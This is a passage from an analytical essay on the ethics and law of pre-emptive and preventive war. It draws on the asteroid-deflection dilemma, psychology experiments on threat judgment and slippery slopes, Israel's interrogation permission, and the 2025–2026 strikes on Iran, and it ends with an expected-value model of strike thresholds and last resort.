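- The threat must be a physical attack on a people. If economic threats counted, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor would have been justified, because Japan depended on imported raw materials that the American navy could have cut off.
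- The danger must come from what the other state intends. Otherwise a country could become a target by emitting large amounts of greenhouse gas.
- A state that might give weapons of mass destruction to terrorists can be a target, but a connection with terrorism in general is not enough. Luban notes that the broader rule would expose dozens of states to attack by dozens of others.

These limits don't fit some existential threats well. A virus that could kill people everywhere makes every country a likely victim, so the rule against intervention by third parties would exclude no country. The requirement of hostile intent would rule out intervention against a peaceful democracy that refused to sign Bostrom's treaty on assemblers, however dangerous its laboratories were.

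The exception also depends on recognising a rogue state in time. Luban himself mentions that Winston Churchill wrote in 1937 that Hitler might still prove to be one of the great figures whose lives enrich history. Shue worries about the opposite mistake. In practice, he says, a rogue state is any government that the American administration of the day calls one, so every government that fears the label has a reason to consider attacking first.

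### Institutions that look for uses

Staying ready to intervene usually requires staff, equipment and a budget. People who depend on that budget have an interest in finding threats, and politicians will often ask them how serious the threats are. This interest can distort their advice even if they don't lie. If Norland set up an office to prevent catastrophes and it found none for ten years, its officials might start to investigate frightening rumours more thoroughly than reassuring ones.

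The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, saw signs of this in proposals to deflect asteroids with nuclear weapons. They write that the idea appealed to parts of the American defence establishment when budgets were falling and missions were changing. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, held a three-day workshop on the subject, and they report that nobody there clearly mentioned that the technology might itself be dangerous. This is suggestive, but the laboratory also had relevant expertise in nuclear explosions, and Sagan and Ostro give no direct evidence of anyone's motives.

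Sagan and Ostro also expected pressure from the public. A thorough survey would track more than 30,000 asteroids at least 100 metres across, and thousands would pass closer than the Moon before astronomers found one about to hit the Earth. People who saw maps of those orbits might demand protection from threats that did not exist. Sagan and Ostro wanted accurate orbits and good public education to prevent such demands.

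Bostrom's 2002 proposal does not call for any such staff, but a government that took it seriously would probably have to hire some.

### Misuse of the capability

Sagan and Ostro were mainly concerned that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. They put the chance of discovering a dangerous asteroid on a collision course in the twenty-first century at about 1 in 5,000, and thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher. If a perfect defence removed all of the natural risk but created a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone would use it to cause an impact, it would make a collision five times as likely.

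Turning a harmless asteroid into a weapon would be harder than deflecting a dangerous one, but not vastly harder. Sagan and Ostro calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. Among the roughly 100 large asteroids then known to cross the Earth's orbit, only about one a century would come close enough for this. But if astronomers found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one, change its orbit and cause the collision. When others objected that only a madman would do this, Sagan and Ostro replied that madmen sometimes govern modern states. In 1945, for example, Hitler ordered the destruction of what Germans would need to survive.

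They proposed to keep searching for asteroids but build no defence until somebody found a real threat. The search would cost about $300 million and would probably give decades of warning, so the world would lose almost nothing by waiting. By the time the world needed a defence, the technology would probably be cheaper and safer.

Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* calls this problem the "deflection dilemma" and returns to it after NASA's DART mission, which deliberately struck a small asteroid and changed its orbit. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues against Sagan's concern. Sagan and Ostro also mention some obstacles for an attacker. Steering an asteroid safely would take a series of explosions, which other countries might detect, and astronomers in many countries would probably be watching any asteroid that came close. But Sagan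 and Ostro doubted that anyone would pay to monitor nuclear explosions 300 million kilometres away.

Their advice to wait depends on having a long warning. They acknowledge this in discussing comets from the outer solar system, which astronomers might see only a few months before impact. Norland could not count on decades of warning about a hidden virus either, so if it waited for proof before building any means of stopping Sudland, it might be too late. But missiles and sabotage software built for that purpose would work equally well against a commercial rival, and a later government could use them that way. The software could also be stolen, and recovering it would be harder than repealing a doctrine.

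### Where the argument fails

Mutual fear depends on an enemy who responds to what one does, and Shue accepts that some enemies do not. He describes "predatory terrorists", who are determined to kill no matter what their victims do, and says that threatening to attack them first gives them no new reason to attack. In Schelling's model, the chance that they will strike is already close to 100%, so no announcement can raise it much. The same exception covers a government firmly committed to attacking, though when Shue wrote, he knew of none in power that had made such a commitment against the United States.

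Even then, a threat can make things worse. A government that expects an attack at any moment may panic and use its worst weapons while it still can. Attacks may also draw in new recruits to replace the people they kill. Shue recalls that in Vietnam, the American count of dead guerrillas and the number still fighting both kept rising. He does not know whether terrorists are like guerrillas in this respect, and suspects that most experts who claim to know are guessing.

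The exception applies only if everyone else can see that they are not targets. Shue says some vagueness can help deterrence, because an enemy who doesn't know what will provoke a response may be careful about everything. But a vague threat to strike first frightens people who had no intention of attacking. He therefore wants the list of targets to be precise and stable. He rejects the idea that listing too many governments is safer than listing too few, because each wrongly listed government gains a reason to strike.

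A narrow, visible trigger might answer much of the argument for restraint. Suppose Norland promises to strike only if independent inspectors find a named virus in a plant and the owner refuses to destroy it. Countries without the virus would have little to fear, and Eastmark could not cite Norland's promise to justify bombing a fertiliser factory. Norland's officials would also have less room to exaggerate. Whether states have copied or stretched such permissions is a historical question, but there is no logical reason to expect a narrow permission to spread as easily as the general one that Luban rejects.

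However, a precise rule covers only dangers that someone has already thought of, and a country could evade it by using a different virus or keeping the inspectors out. If Norland then widened the rule to cover anything comparable, or treated a refusal to admit inspectors as proof of guilt, it would bring back much of the uncertainty that the precise rule had removed.

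## Evidence on whether permission to strike first spreads

Nobody can randomly assign states permission to strike first, so the evidence on whether such permission spreads comes from psychology experiments, from governments that allowed themselves exceptional measures at home, and from what states did after the United States published its National Security Strategy in 2002.

### Judging threats when threats become rare

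An office that looks for threats may lower its standard for what counts as one when it stops finding them. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested a simple version of this. They showed 48 Harvard students 800 computer-generated faces each, for half a second per face, and asked whether the person was a threat. The faces came from a set of 60 that ranged from harmless to menacing. For half the students, about 50% of the faces came from the more menacing half of the set throughout. For the rest, that share fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 faces.

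Students who saw fewer and fewer menacing faces began to call faces threatening that they would earlier have called harmless, while students who saw a constant mix judged a given face the same way throughout. The same thing happened when 84 students acted as an ethics committee. As plainly unethical research proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4%, the students rejected more of the doubtful ones. In one doubtful proposal, researchers would give people a plant that causes itching and present it as a remedy for itching.

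In experiments by Levari and colleagues with dots that ranged from purple to blue, students called more dots blue as blue dots became rarer. They did so even when the researchers warned them of this change or told them to judge consistently. A $10 bonus for the five most consistent people in one group seems to have weakened the effect, but those students still ended up calling more dots blue. When blue dots became more common, students called fewer dots blue.

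If officials behave like these students, an office could gradually begin to intervene without good reason, even if its staff were honest and unconcerned about its budget. After ten quiet years, Norland's analysts might mistake an ordinary vaccine plant for a weapons programme. But nobody in these experiments told the students when they were wrong, and such feedback matters a great deal.

In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had people do the dot task twice, once with feedback after every answer and once without. Blue dots fell from 50% to 10% of the total each time. Without feedback, the 51 people in the analysis widened their idea of blue, as before. With feedback, they narrowed it and began to miss blue dots. An experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the task with feedback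 first showed no widening when they later did it without. Lyu and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation of airport screening, in which people missed many more guns and knives when these became rare. Rarity can therefore lead people either to see threats that are not there or to overlook real ones.

A government that waits learns something from whether the predicted attack comes, but striking first often destroys the evidence, as Norland would by bombing the plant. On this account, the number of threats a government perceives would grow most if it strikes readily and seldom investigates afterwards. This is a guess, though, and a cabinet has far longer than half a second to decide.

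### What makes a slope slippery

A slippery slope argument is an objection that accepting a proposal will lead people to accept something worse. Textbooks often list it as a fallacy. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, argue that some of these arguments are reasonable because accepting one case can change how people classify the next.

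An earlier paper, Corner, Hahn and Oaksford's *The Slippery Slope Argument* (2006), gives the numbers for one such experiment. Students read that Finland protects land with an "unusually high number" of large animal species. Places with 224 and 259 species had qualified, and places with 114 and 149 had not. The students had to decide whether a place with 179 qualified. One group first learned that a place with 194 species had also qualified, and the other learned the same about a place with 218.

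That one extra case decided the answer for most students. When it had 194 species, 11 of 15 said the place with 179 should qualify, but none of 15 did when it had 218. The answers differed because 179 is closer to 194 than to the rejected 149, but closer to 149 than to 218.

Another 30 students rated an argument that the extra place should not be protected because the place with 179 species would then qualify too. They found it more convincing when the extra place had 194 species, rating it 4 on average, against 2.6 in the other version. The 194-species version was also the one in which other students did go on to let the place with 179 species qualify.

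Corner (2008), in *The Bayesian Approach to Informal Argumentation*, then checked whether individuals change their minds. He asked 40 students whether they would protect the place with 179 species, once after they saw the case with 218 and again after they saw the one with 194. A minority said yes the first time and half said yes the second time, and nobody switched from yes to no.

The parallel with first strikes is fairly close. Suppose governments agree that Norland would be justified in destroying aircraft on a runway but not in attacking a country merely for growing rich. If they then accept a raid on a half-built plant, defenders of the next raid can compare it to that one instead of to the strike on the aircraft, and an attack on a country's scientists may start to look like a small step.

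However, the students were given only the vague phrase "unusually high number". If the rule had required 200 species, the place with 194 could not have qualified and the slide would probably not have started. The experiment therefore supports having a precise trigger as much as it supports having no permission at all. It also left out everything that usually holds states back, such as cost, opponents and the risk of defeat. Anderson et al. (2025) note in *And the next thing you know* that there have been only a few lines of empirical research on the psychology of slippery slopes.

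### Israel's permission for pressure in interrogation

In 1987 an Israeli commission tried to write a narrow permission for interrogators to use force in emergencies. The government had appointed the commission, led by Supreme Court judge Moshe Landau, after scandals suggested that the General Security Service, Israel's internal security agency, was lying about how it questioned Palestinian prisoners. According to the Los Angeles Times (1987), the commission condemned interrogators for regularly lying in court but condoned "a moderate amount of physical pressure" when other methods failed. It also set detailed guidelines for the use of force.

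The Landau commission's permission included versions of proportionality and last resort, but it loosened imminence from the start. The commission relied on the defence of necessity in Israeli criminal law, which excuses a lesser evil that prevents a greater one. In the extract in the ICRC's *Report of the Landau Enquiry Commission of 1987*, the commissioners say that the harm of terrorism justifies action "not only when such an act is imminent" but also when it is likely to happen at any moment. An interrogator could believe that almost any member of an armed group met this looser standard.

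The Israeli human rights organisation B'Tselem later interviewed 41 people who had been interrogated. They described beatings, long periods without sleep and hours tied up in confined spaces with sacks over their heads. According to B'Tselem (1992), none of them had been guilty or even suspected of the kind of terrorist activity for which the commission had allowed pressure. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported B'Tselem's estimate that interrogators had tortured at least 5,000 of the 25,000 Palestinians jailed in the previous year.

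These figures are limited because the forty-one interviewees were not a random sample and B'Tselem was campaigning against the practice. JTA's *Israel Rejects Report by Amnesty International* records the Justice Ministry's complaint that Palestinians had a motive to invent allegations of torture. The ministry also denied that the commission had condoned "moderate physical pressure", which is hard to reconcile with the commission's published findings. Israel could have answered the critics by publishing the guidelines, but Human Rights Watch reported that it refused to disclose the classified appendix containing them.

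If the estimates are roughly right, interrogators routinely used a permission meant for emergencies. It is much less clear that the permission caused the abuse. Amnesty International writes that torture of Palestinians was already widespread in the 1970s and 1980s, when the authorities denied it. There is no comparable estimate for those years, so nobody can say whether one in five was an increase. B'Tselem thought that the most severe torture was becoming less common, while beatings and sleep deprivation had become routine. The commission may have moderated an existing practice while making it more respectable and harder to end.

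In September 1999, Israel's Supreme Court held that the security service had no legal authority to use such methods, though an interrogator facing prosecution could still plead necessity (Imseis, *"Moderate" Torture On Trial*). B'Tselem's *Torture and Abuse in Interrogation* describes the ill-treatment as routine until the late 1990s, so the ruling seems to have reduced it. But HaMoked and B'Tselem reported in 2007 that interrogators still used "exceptional" methods in what officials called ticking-bomb cases, and that officials customarily approved these methods afterwards.

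So a permission can shrink as well as spread, but here it took twelve years and a court that the security service had to obey. A powerful state that strikes first faces no such court. The second stage also shows a risk in Buchanan and Keohane's idea of reviewing strikes afterwards, because a review is of little use if the reviewers nearly always approve.

### Emergency powers and democratic decline

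Emergency powers are a better-studied form of readiness. They let a government set aside ordinary limits during a crisis, on the understanding that it will restore them later. *Autocratization by Decree* (Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, 2021) compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If the risk were, hypothetically, 4% in ordinary times, it would be 7% during an emergency.

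The comparison covers many countries, so it is less likely than the history of the Landau Commission to be skewed by one unusual case. But the emergencies may not have caused the decline. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has a reason to declare an emergency, and a civil war or an economic collapse can cause both the emergency and the decline. By these figures, most democracies also go through an emergency without declining.

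The study is also about governments using powers against their own citizens and rivals, which can keep them in office. A first strike abroad does not usually bring the same reward, although a government can use a war to justify emergency powers at home.

### Governments that borrowed the American doctrine

Several governments quickly adopted the language of the 2002 strategy. In December 2002, two months after bombs in Bali killed 88 Australians, Prime Minister John Howard said he would be prepared to strike terrorists in another country if nothing else could stop an attack. Governments in South-East Asia protested. In February 2003, a North Korean official said pre-emptive attack was not an exclusive right of the United States. India's foreign minister, Yashwant Sinha, came very close to the precedent Kissinger had warned about when he said in April 2003 that India had a better case for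 pre-emptive action against Pakistan than the United States had against Iraq.

None of these governments carried out such an attack in the next few years, and India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire in Kashmir in November 2003. India bombed a target at Balakot in Pakistan in February 2019, and its foreign secretary called the strike pre-emptive. But that was almost sixteen years after Sinha's remark, and it followed a suicide bombing that had killed 40 Indian police officers in Kashmir. Each of these governments already had an enemy and a reason to sound tough. The quotations are therefore poor evidence that the American claim led other states to use force, though they are good evidence that those states noticed the claim and wanted the same right.

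Russia has used the language of pre-emption to justify an actual war. In a May 2022 speech, Vladimir Putin described that year's invasion of Ukraine as a pre-emptive response to aggression. But he had also claimed that Ukraine was committing genocide and that separatists had asked for his help, so he would probably have invaded without this justification. The American precedent may have made it awkward for other countries to object, which is a real harm, but it is unlikely to have caused the invasion.

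Public speeches can't show that the doctrine caused a war, because that would require evidence that an undecided government relied on the American claim in its private deliberations and would otherwise have held back.

### Why pre-emptive wars are rare

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars among all the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six Day War. He thought even these had causes besides the fear of an imminent attack. He argued that governments usually hold back because being seen to attack first is very damaging politically.

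Rivals have armed, mobilised and distrusted one another for two centuries, but this has seldom led to war in the way Schelling's burglar story would suggest. That record is strong evidence against the view that mutual fear easily produces wars. It fits Schelling's more reassuring result, that the two sides' fears do not keep increasing each other when both understand the situation.

Reiter counted only three pre-emptive wars in almost two centuries, but one was the First World War. He did not count preventive wars, which are the main worry about the 2002 doctrine, so his count is much weaker evidence about them. His explanation for why pre-emptive wars are rare also supports critics of a wider permission. If governments hold back because other countries would blame them for attacking first, a rule that removed the blame could make such attacks more common.

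The years after the invasion of Iraq are also evidence against a steady spread, because the failure of the Bush doctrine there seems to have made its next use less likely. Francis Fukuyama, a political theorist who had once supported removing Saddam Hussein, wrote in *After Neoconservatism* (2006) that the doctrine was "in shambles". The invaders had not found the weapons of mass destruction they were looking for, and the war had become very expensive. The Bush administration's next strategy, published in March 2006, kept pre-emption, but President Obama's 2010 strategy promised to exhaust other options before war whenever possible.

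It was reasonable to think so at the time. In June 2025, however, Israel and then the United States attacked Iran.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began its attack on 13 June. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had recently taken steps to turn its enriched uranium into weapons and could have a bomb within a year, or perhaps a few months. Israel told the Security Council that it was acting against an existential and imminent threat. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. It wrote to the Council that it was defending Israel and aimed to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and prevent Iran from getting and using a nuclear weapon.

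Iran's uranium stockpile was a real cause for concern. International inspectors had reported about 400 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and far beyond what a power station needs. But the head of the inspectorate, Rafael Grossi, said it had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. In March, the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran was not building one.

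Even if Iran could have had a bomb within a year, that did not mean it would attack within a year, so the threat was not imminent in the ordinary sense of being close in time. Israel had a better argument under the other measure of imminence, that its last good chance to stop the programme was passing. In *Is Israel's Use of Force Against Iran Justified by Self-Defence?* (2025), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic considered that kind of argument and concluded that the attack was almost certainly illegal on the public evidence, which did not show that Iran was about to attack or that force was the only way to stop it.

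Later events also count against the claim that this was the last chance. President Trump said the American bombs had "obliterated" the sites, but eight months later he said Iran was rebuilding its programme.

### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By early March, according to Zee News' *Is the war launched by the United States and Israel against Iran legal?*, the Iranian Red Crescent had counted more than 780 deaths in Iran. They included 165 girls and staff killed in a strike on a school in Minab, for which neither attacker had accepted responsibility. Iran fired back at Israel and at places in the region that housed American bases, and called this self-defence.

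American and Israeli officials again described the attack as pre-emptive. The Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026) reports that they spoke of imminent missile and nuclear threats but presented no detailed public evidence. Zee News sets out three more specific justifications:

- Trump said that Iran was pursuing nuclear weapons that could threaten American allies and eventually reach the United States.
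- Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, said that the United States knew Israel was about to attack and expected Iran to hit American targets in response, so it had to strike first.
- Isaac Herzog, Israel's president, said that Iran's alleged bomb programme was justification enough.

Trump and Herzog were describing prevention, since a threat expected "eventually" is not imminent. Rubio did describe an attack that could have come within days, but it would have been retaliation for an attack by America's own ally. On that reasoning, two allies could create an imminent threat whenever they liked, with one preparing to strike and the other claiming to fear the response. The United States also had an obvious alternative to force, which was to press Israel not to attack. Israel might have refused, but Rubio's argument works only if there was some reason to think it would.

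Many lawyers rejected the official case. Chris Gevers, a South African law professor, told the Mail & Guardian that the legal test is whether an attack is imminent, not whether a state has dangerous capabilities. If capability were enough, he said, states would decide for themselves when the Charter applied to them. Mahmoud Patel, a professor at the University of the Western Cape, pointed out that Netanyahu had named regime change as an aim, which is hard to fit within a right to stop an attack. Gurmendi (2026), in *International Law Is Clear. Trump's War on Iran Is Illegal*, notes that neither country went to the Security Council beforehand. The United States wrote to the Council after the war started, but Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026) that the letter fails to identify a legal basis for the attack.

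Grunstein (2026), a retired attorney, defends the war in *War against Iran*. He argues mainly that it did not begin in February, because Iran has been waging war on the United States, directly or through allied groups, for almost 47 years. A country already at war, he argues, does not need a new imminent threat before each operation. He also lists what he sees as preparations for an Iranian attack, including naval deployments in the Strait of Hormuz, new missiles and drones, rehearsals of swarm attacks, and a nuclear programme about to produce a weapon. He says Iran's behaviour after the strikes confirms the danger, because by early March it had effectively closed the strait and was attacking tankers.

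Some of this is convincing, because repeated attacks by a state or the groups it controls are much better evidence of hostility than a weapons programme alone. Both Ferzan and Luban would take such a record into account. But if 47 years of hostility remove the need for imminence, Iran could make the same argument about the United States, particularly after the bombing of June 2025, and each side would then be free to attack at any time. A country that expected to be bombed would also make most of the preparations that Grunstein lists. Iran closed the strait after the strikes, which shows that it was able to but doesn't show that it would have done so if left alone.

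### What Iran can show about spread

The two attacks look like a slippery slope. The first was a short campaign in which the United States hit three nuclear sites. The second killed a head of state, and Israel, at least, aimed to replace the country's government. Officials called both attacks "pre-emptive". The first could have been the nearby case that made the second easier to accept, like the place with 194 species.

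But the same two governments attacked the same enemy over much the same programme, so they may simply have acted for the same reasons both times, without any change in what they considered permissible. Israel had also bombed Osirak in 1981, long before the United States published its doctrine, so it did not get the idea of striking first from it.

The first strike may have led to the second in another way. Corner and colleagues describe a slippery slope, proposed by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in which nobody changes their opinion. Some British voters might prefer no identity cards to compulsory ones, but prefer compulsory cards to a costly voluntary scheme. Once voluntary cards exist, those voters might support making them compulsory. Similarly, someone could have opposed any war with Iran in early 2025 and still have thought, a year later, that a wounded and angry Iran rebuilding its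 programme was the worst of the possible outcomes. A limited strike can make a larger one look better than stopping. A precise legal trigger would not prevent this, because the problem comes from the results of the first strike, however the rule is worded.

It would be a clearer sign of spread if a third country cited the attacks on Iran to justify an attack of its own. Iran's claims of self-defence are not a good example, because Iran had already been attacked and did not need a wider permission to respond.

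By the summer of 2026, the war had not fully ended. *Iran says defensive strikes on Israeli targets were legitimate self-defense* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster PressTV, reports that the government defended new strikes on Israel in June, after a truce agreed on 8 April. In mid-July, according to PressTV's *Iran calls on UNSC to halt US aggression, reaffirms right to self-defense* (2026), Iran asked the Security Council to halt ongoing American attacks. The United States can veto any resolution the Council proposes in response.

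## How to state the principle so that it can be tested

Much of the argument over Iran was about whether the threat was serious enough to justify war. People can't settle that without agreeing how likely and how destructive a threat has to be, but most versions of the principle give no figure for either. We can use a simple model to calculate such a figure.

### The threshold probability

Suppose Norland is deciding whether to bomb Sudland's half-built plant. Four quantities matter:

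- p is the probability that Sudland will release the virus if Norland does nothing.
- L is the loss if it does, measured here in deaths.
- e is the effectiveness of bombing, meaning the share of that loss it would avert on average.
- C is the cost of bombing, meaning the deaths it would cause in both countries.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. Bombing reduces this by peL but costs C, so it is better than doing nothing when

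p × e × L > C

The threshold probability is therefore C / (e × L). Suppose the virus would kill 1,000,000 people (L), bombing and the fighting afterwards would kill 50,000 (C), and bombing has a 50% chance of working (e). The threshold is then 50,000 / 500,000, or 10%. If the probability of an attack is 20%, bombing averts 100,000 expected deaths and causes 50,000.

A government that always struck at the 10% threshold would be wrong nine times out of ten. Its ten strikes would kill 500,000 people to save, on average, the same number. Most people would want a better ratio, because the formula treats a death that Norland causes as no worse than a death it fails to prevent. One can correct this by giving extra weight to the deaths Norland causes, at least among people who are not liable to be harmed. Counting each of these deaths five times raises the threshold to 50%, and counting each nine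 times raises it to 90%. Huntsman's *Just Strike*, a guide for military commanders, builds on a related idea from the philosopher Seth Lazar, who combines expected-value reasoning with people's rights. There is no agreed way to choose the weight, though, and the threshold depends heavily on it.

In the model, a single extra intervention is enough to undo the benefit. If Norland's raid encourages Eastmark to bomb a harmless factory, and this too kills 50,000 people, the net saving disappears. Someone who fears a slippery slope therefore doesn't need to predict a long series of wars.

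Some officials have preferred a fixed probability threshold. Wachter, in *Doyle Addresses Issue of preemptive Strikes in New Book*, describes Vice President Dick Cheney's "one percent doctrine", under which even a 1% chance of an attack with weapons of mass destruction justified striking first. If a strike has the death toll and effectiveness assumed here, 1% is the right threshold for an attack that would kill ten million people, but for an attack that would kill 100,000, a strike at 1% would save an expected 500 lives and kill 50,000 people.

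### The value of waiting

Norland could also wait for conclusive evidence and bomb only if the threat turned out to be real. It would then avoid killing 50,000 people for nothing in the 80% of cases where there is no threat. The drawback is that bombing might work less well by then. If e′ is its effectiveness later, the expected saving from waiting is

p × (e′ × L − C)

With p at 20%, this equals 50,000 when e′ is 30%. Waiting is therefore better than bombing now as long as bombing later would still be more than 30% effective. In general, waiting is better when

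e′ > e − C(1 − p) / (pL)

The last term is the most effectiveness that Norland can lose by waiting and still be better off than if it acted now. At a probability of 20% it can lose 20 percentage points, but at 90% it can lose only about half a point. A government therefore has much more to gain by waiting when it is unsure than when it is nearly certain.

Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, reaches the same conclusion without the formula. He argues that urgency matters only because people usually make fewer mistakes when they have more time, so it is not a separate moral condition. God, who makes no mistakes, could be justified in acting early even if waiting would do no harm.

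The calculation assumes that the evidence arrives before the virus does. If there were only an even chance of that, and Norland refused to act without proof, waiting would save 45,000 lives in expectation even if bombing stayed 50% effective. That is slightly worse than bombing now. If Sudland were about to divide the virus among a hundred hidden stores, waiting a day would make bombing almost useless, and Norland would have to decide on the evidence it had.

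In *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention*, Vergara compares a 5% chance of an attack in three days with a 95% chance of one in ten years. In both cases the defender must strike immediately or lose the ability to repel the attack. As in McMahan's Paralysis Case, the distant but likely attack seems to give the better reason to use force, and the worked example gives the same result. But certainty can't be the only test, because if the attack in three days would kill ten million people, even a 5% chance would be well above the threshold. The distant case also depends on the stipulation that the defender must act now, since ten years would normally leave plenty of time to try something else.

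### False alarms

Norland would need a basis for its 20%, and even very good intelligence can mislead about how likely a threat is. Suppose a test correctly flags 99% of secret weapons plants and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. If it flags the plant in Sudland, the probability that the plant is making weapons still depends on the base rate, meaning how common weapons plants are among the plants that Norland tests. A minister who concludes from the test alone that the plant is almost certainly making weapons could therefore be wrong.

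Suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000. Among 100,000 plants, 100 make weapons and the test flags 99 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless and the test flags 999 of them. So of the 1,098 plants it flags, only 9% make weapons. This is just below the 10% threshold, so bombing every flagged plant would kill about 5,000 more people per strike than it saved.

A second test of the same quality would raise the probability to about 91% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but often they would not be. Dipert points out that some of Saddam Hussein's senior commanders believed Iraq had chemical weapons, so the United States could have recruited several of them as spies and still been wrong.

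People can also disagree about the base rate. One in 1,000 might be about right for fermentation plants in general. But Norland's generals could say that the relevant group is secret plants run by the armies of hostile countries, of which perhaps one in ten makes weapons. With that base rate, the same flag implies a 92% probability that the plant makes weapons. Both sides could be sincere, and the choice between 9% and 92% would probably decide whether there was a war.

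Dipert suggests that analysts also examine each source's record. He borrows this from Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst who wanted reports to state the probability that a claim was mistaken, based on how often similar information from that source had been wrong. A government that has never kept such a record has no good basis for saying 20% instead of 2%.

### When everyone could die

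If the virus could kill all eight billion people alive, the threshold falls from 10% to 1 in 80,000. The base rate of 1 in 1,000 is eighty times that, so under the formula Norland should bomb every such plant without testing it. Even a plant that passed the test would fall only just under the threshold, with about a 1 in 99,000 chance of making weapons.

Cremer and Kemp worry about this combination of enormous stakes and small probabilities. An intelligence service can perhaps distinguish a 5% chance from a 50% chance, but it is hard to imagine what evidence would distinguish 1 in 80,000 from 1 in 8,000,000. Counting each death that Norland causes as five deaths raises the threshold only to 1 in 16,000. The objection about spread is also much weaker here, because at a probability of 20% the strike would save almost 800 million lives in expectation, and it would take nearly 16,000 unwarranted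 strikes to cancel that benefit.

Part of the problem is that the assumed death toll from the strike has stayed at 50,000 while the stakes have grown. If there is a 1% chance that the strike starts a war that kills everyone, the expected death toll is about 80 million and the threshold rises to 2%. For a strike that is 50% effective, the threshold is always at least twice the chance that the strike itself causes extinction. Including this risk makes the formula much less likely to justify striking a nuclear power, but hardly changes the result for a small country with no powerful allies.

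Thresholds for action can be lower still. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives an acceptable extinction risk of 10^-20 or less from what we owe to future people. This may be a reasonable ideal for the risks a society creates. Tonn does not suggest it as a trigger for force, and it would be absurd as one, because nobody could show that a suspicious laboratory was that safe.

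*Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (Tonn and Stiefel, 2014) describes six levels of action that society should consider once the risk of extinction exceeds the acceptable level. They range from doing nothing to an "extreme war footing", which means organising whole economies to reduce the risk, not attacking anyone. The threshold for acting on a risk can therefore be much lower than the threshold for using force. For example, a 1 in 80,000 chance might justify paying for inspectors.

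They also give each risk a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number. One could limit the use of force by requiring even the lower probability to be above the threshold. For a rumour, the range might be zero to 1%, so Norland could not bomb. For a captured plan supported by photographs, it might be 20% to 60%. But with a truly new technology, the lower probability might stay at zero until it was too late.

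### What last resort should mean

A strike can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than some other option. The American judge Richard Posner also considers better defences in an example that Crooked Timber's *Posner and Becker Comedy Gold* (2004) mockingly quotes. In the example, an enemy has a 50% chance of launching an attack that would cost the victim 100. Spending 15 on better defences would cut the expected loss from 50 to 20, for a total cost of 35. A preventive strike today would cost 5 and remove the danger. Posner concludes that the strike is justified on these numbers, and offers Germany's reoccupation of the Rhineland in 1936 as a historical example.

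He is right to compare the strike with a good defence. But he assumes the strike is certain to work and counts only the victim's losses. If it also inflicted losses of 40 on people in the other country who would otherwise have been left in peace, the total would be 45 and defence would be better.

The same kind of comparison can rule out Norland's raid. Suppose that inspections, in return for a trade deal, would avert 30% of the expected loss and have downsides equivalent to 1,000 deaths. At a probability of 20%, they would save a net 59,000 expected lives, against 50,000 for bombing. Bombing isn't the best option available, even though it would avert more of the expected loss.

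This is the sensible meaning of last resort: no better option is left. The phrase suggests something different, that the government has already tried everything else. Walzer objects that on a literal reading, "we can never reach lastness", because a government can always send another envoy or give sanctions another month. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, quotes this objection and distinguishes four possible versions of the condition:

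- The state has tried every peaceful option.
- War is necessary, because no peaceful option could achieve the aim.
- The state has given every peaceful option with a reasonable chance of success a reasonable time to work.
- No option that would work is less harmful than war.

Aloyo rejects the first three because each can require a peaceful policy that kills more innocent people than force would. He imagines that, shortly after the Rwandan genocide began, negotiations had a reasonable chance of ending it but would take two weeks. Armed intervention would have killed half as many people as the murderers did in that time, and most of those it killed would have been fighters. A rule requiring negotiations first would have been terrible in that case. Sanctions can also do great harm. Aloyo cites a study by Susan Allen and David Lektzian in which major sanctions reduced healthy life expectancy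 more than twice as much as major military conflicts did.

Whether to try something milder first depends on how much less effective the harsher intervention would become during the delay. Suppose talks with Sudland have a 10% chance of ending the threat completely. If bombing would be only 20% effective by the time the talks failed, it would no longer be worth doing. Talking first would then save only 20,000 lives in expectation, so Norland should bomb now. But if bombing would still be 45% effective, talking first would save 56,000, and Norland should do so even though the talks will probably fail.

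Aloyo would drop the last resort condition because one account of proportionality already requires a state to choose the least harmful way of achieving its aim. *A threshold account of last resort in the ethics of war* (2024) defends the condition as essential. Aloyo may be right that the most plausible version of it is logically redundant. But a separate condition is useful in practice, because a government that only has to show that a strike is better than doing nothing can avoid discussing inspections.

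Walzer's other reason for keeping it is that war regularly brings horrors nobody predicted. Aloyo answers that a government should include this uncertainty in its estimate of the harm. It should, but governments planning a war are often too optimistic, so it seems safer to presume against force unless the advantage is large.

### How the published criteria differ

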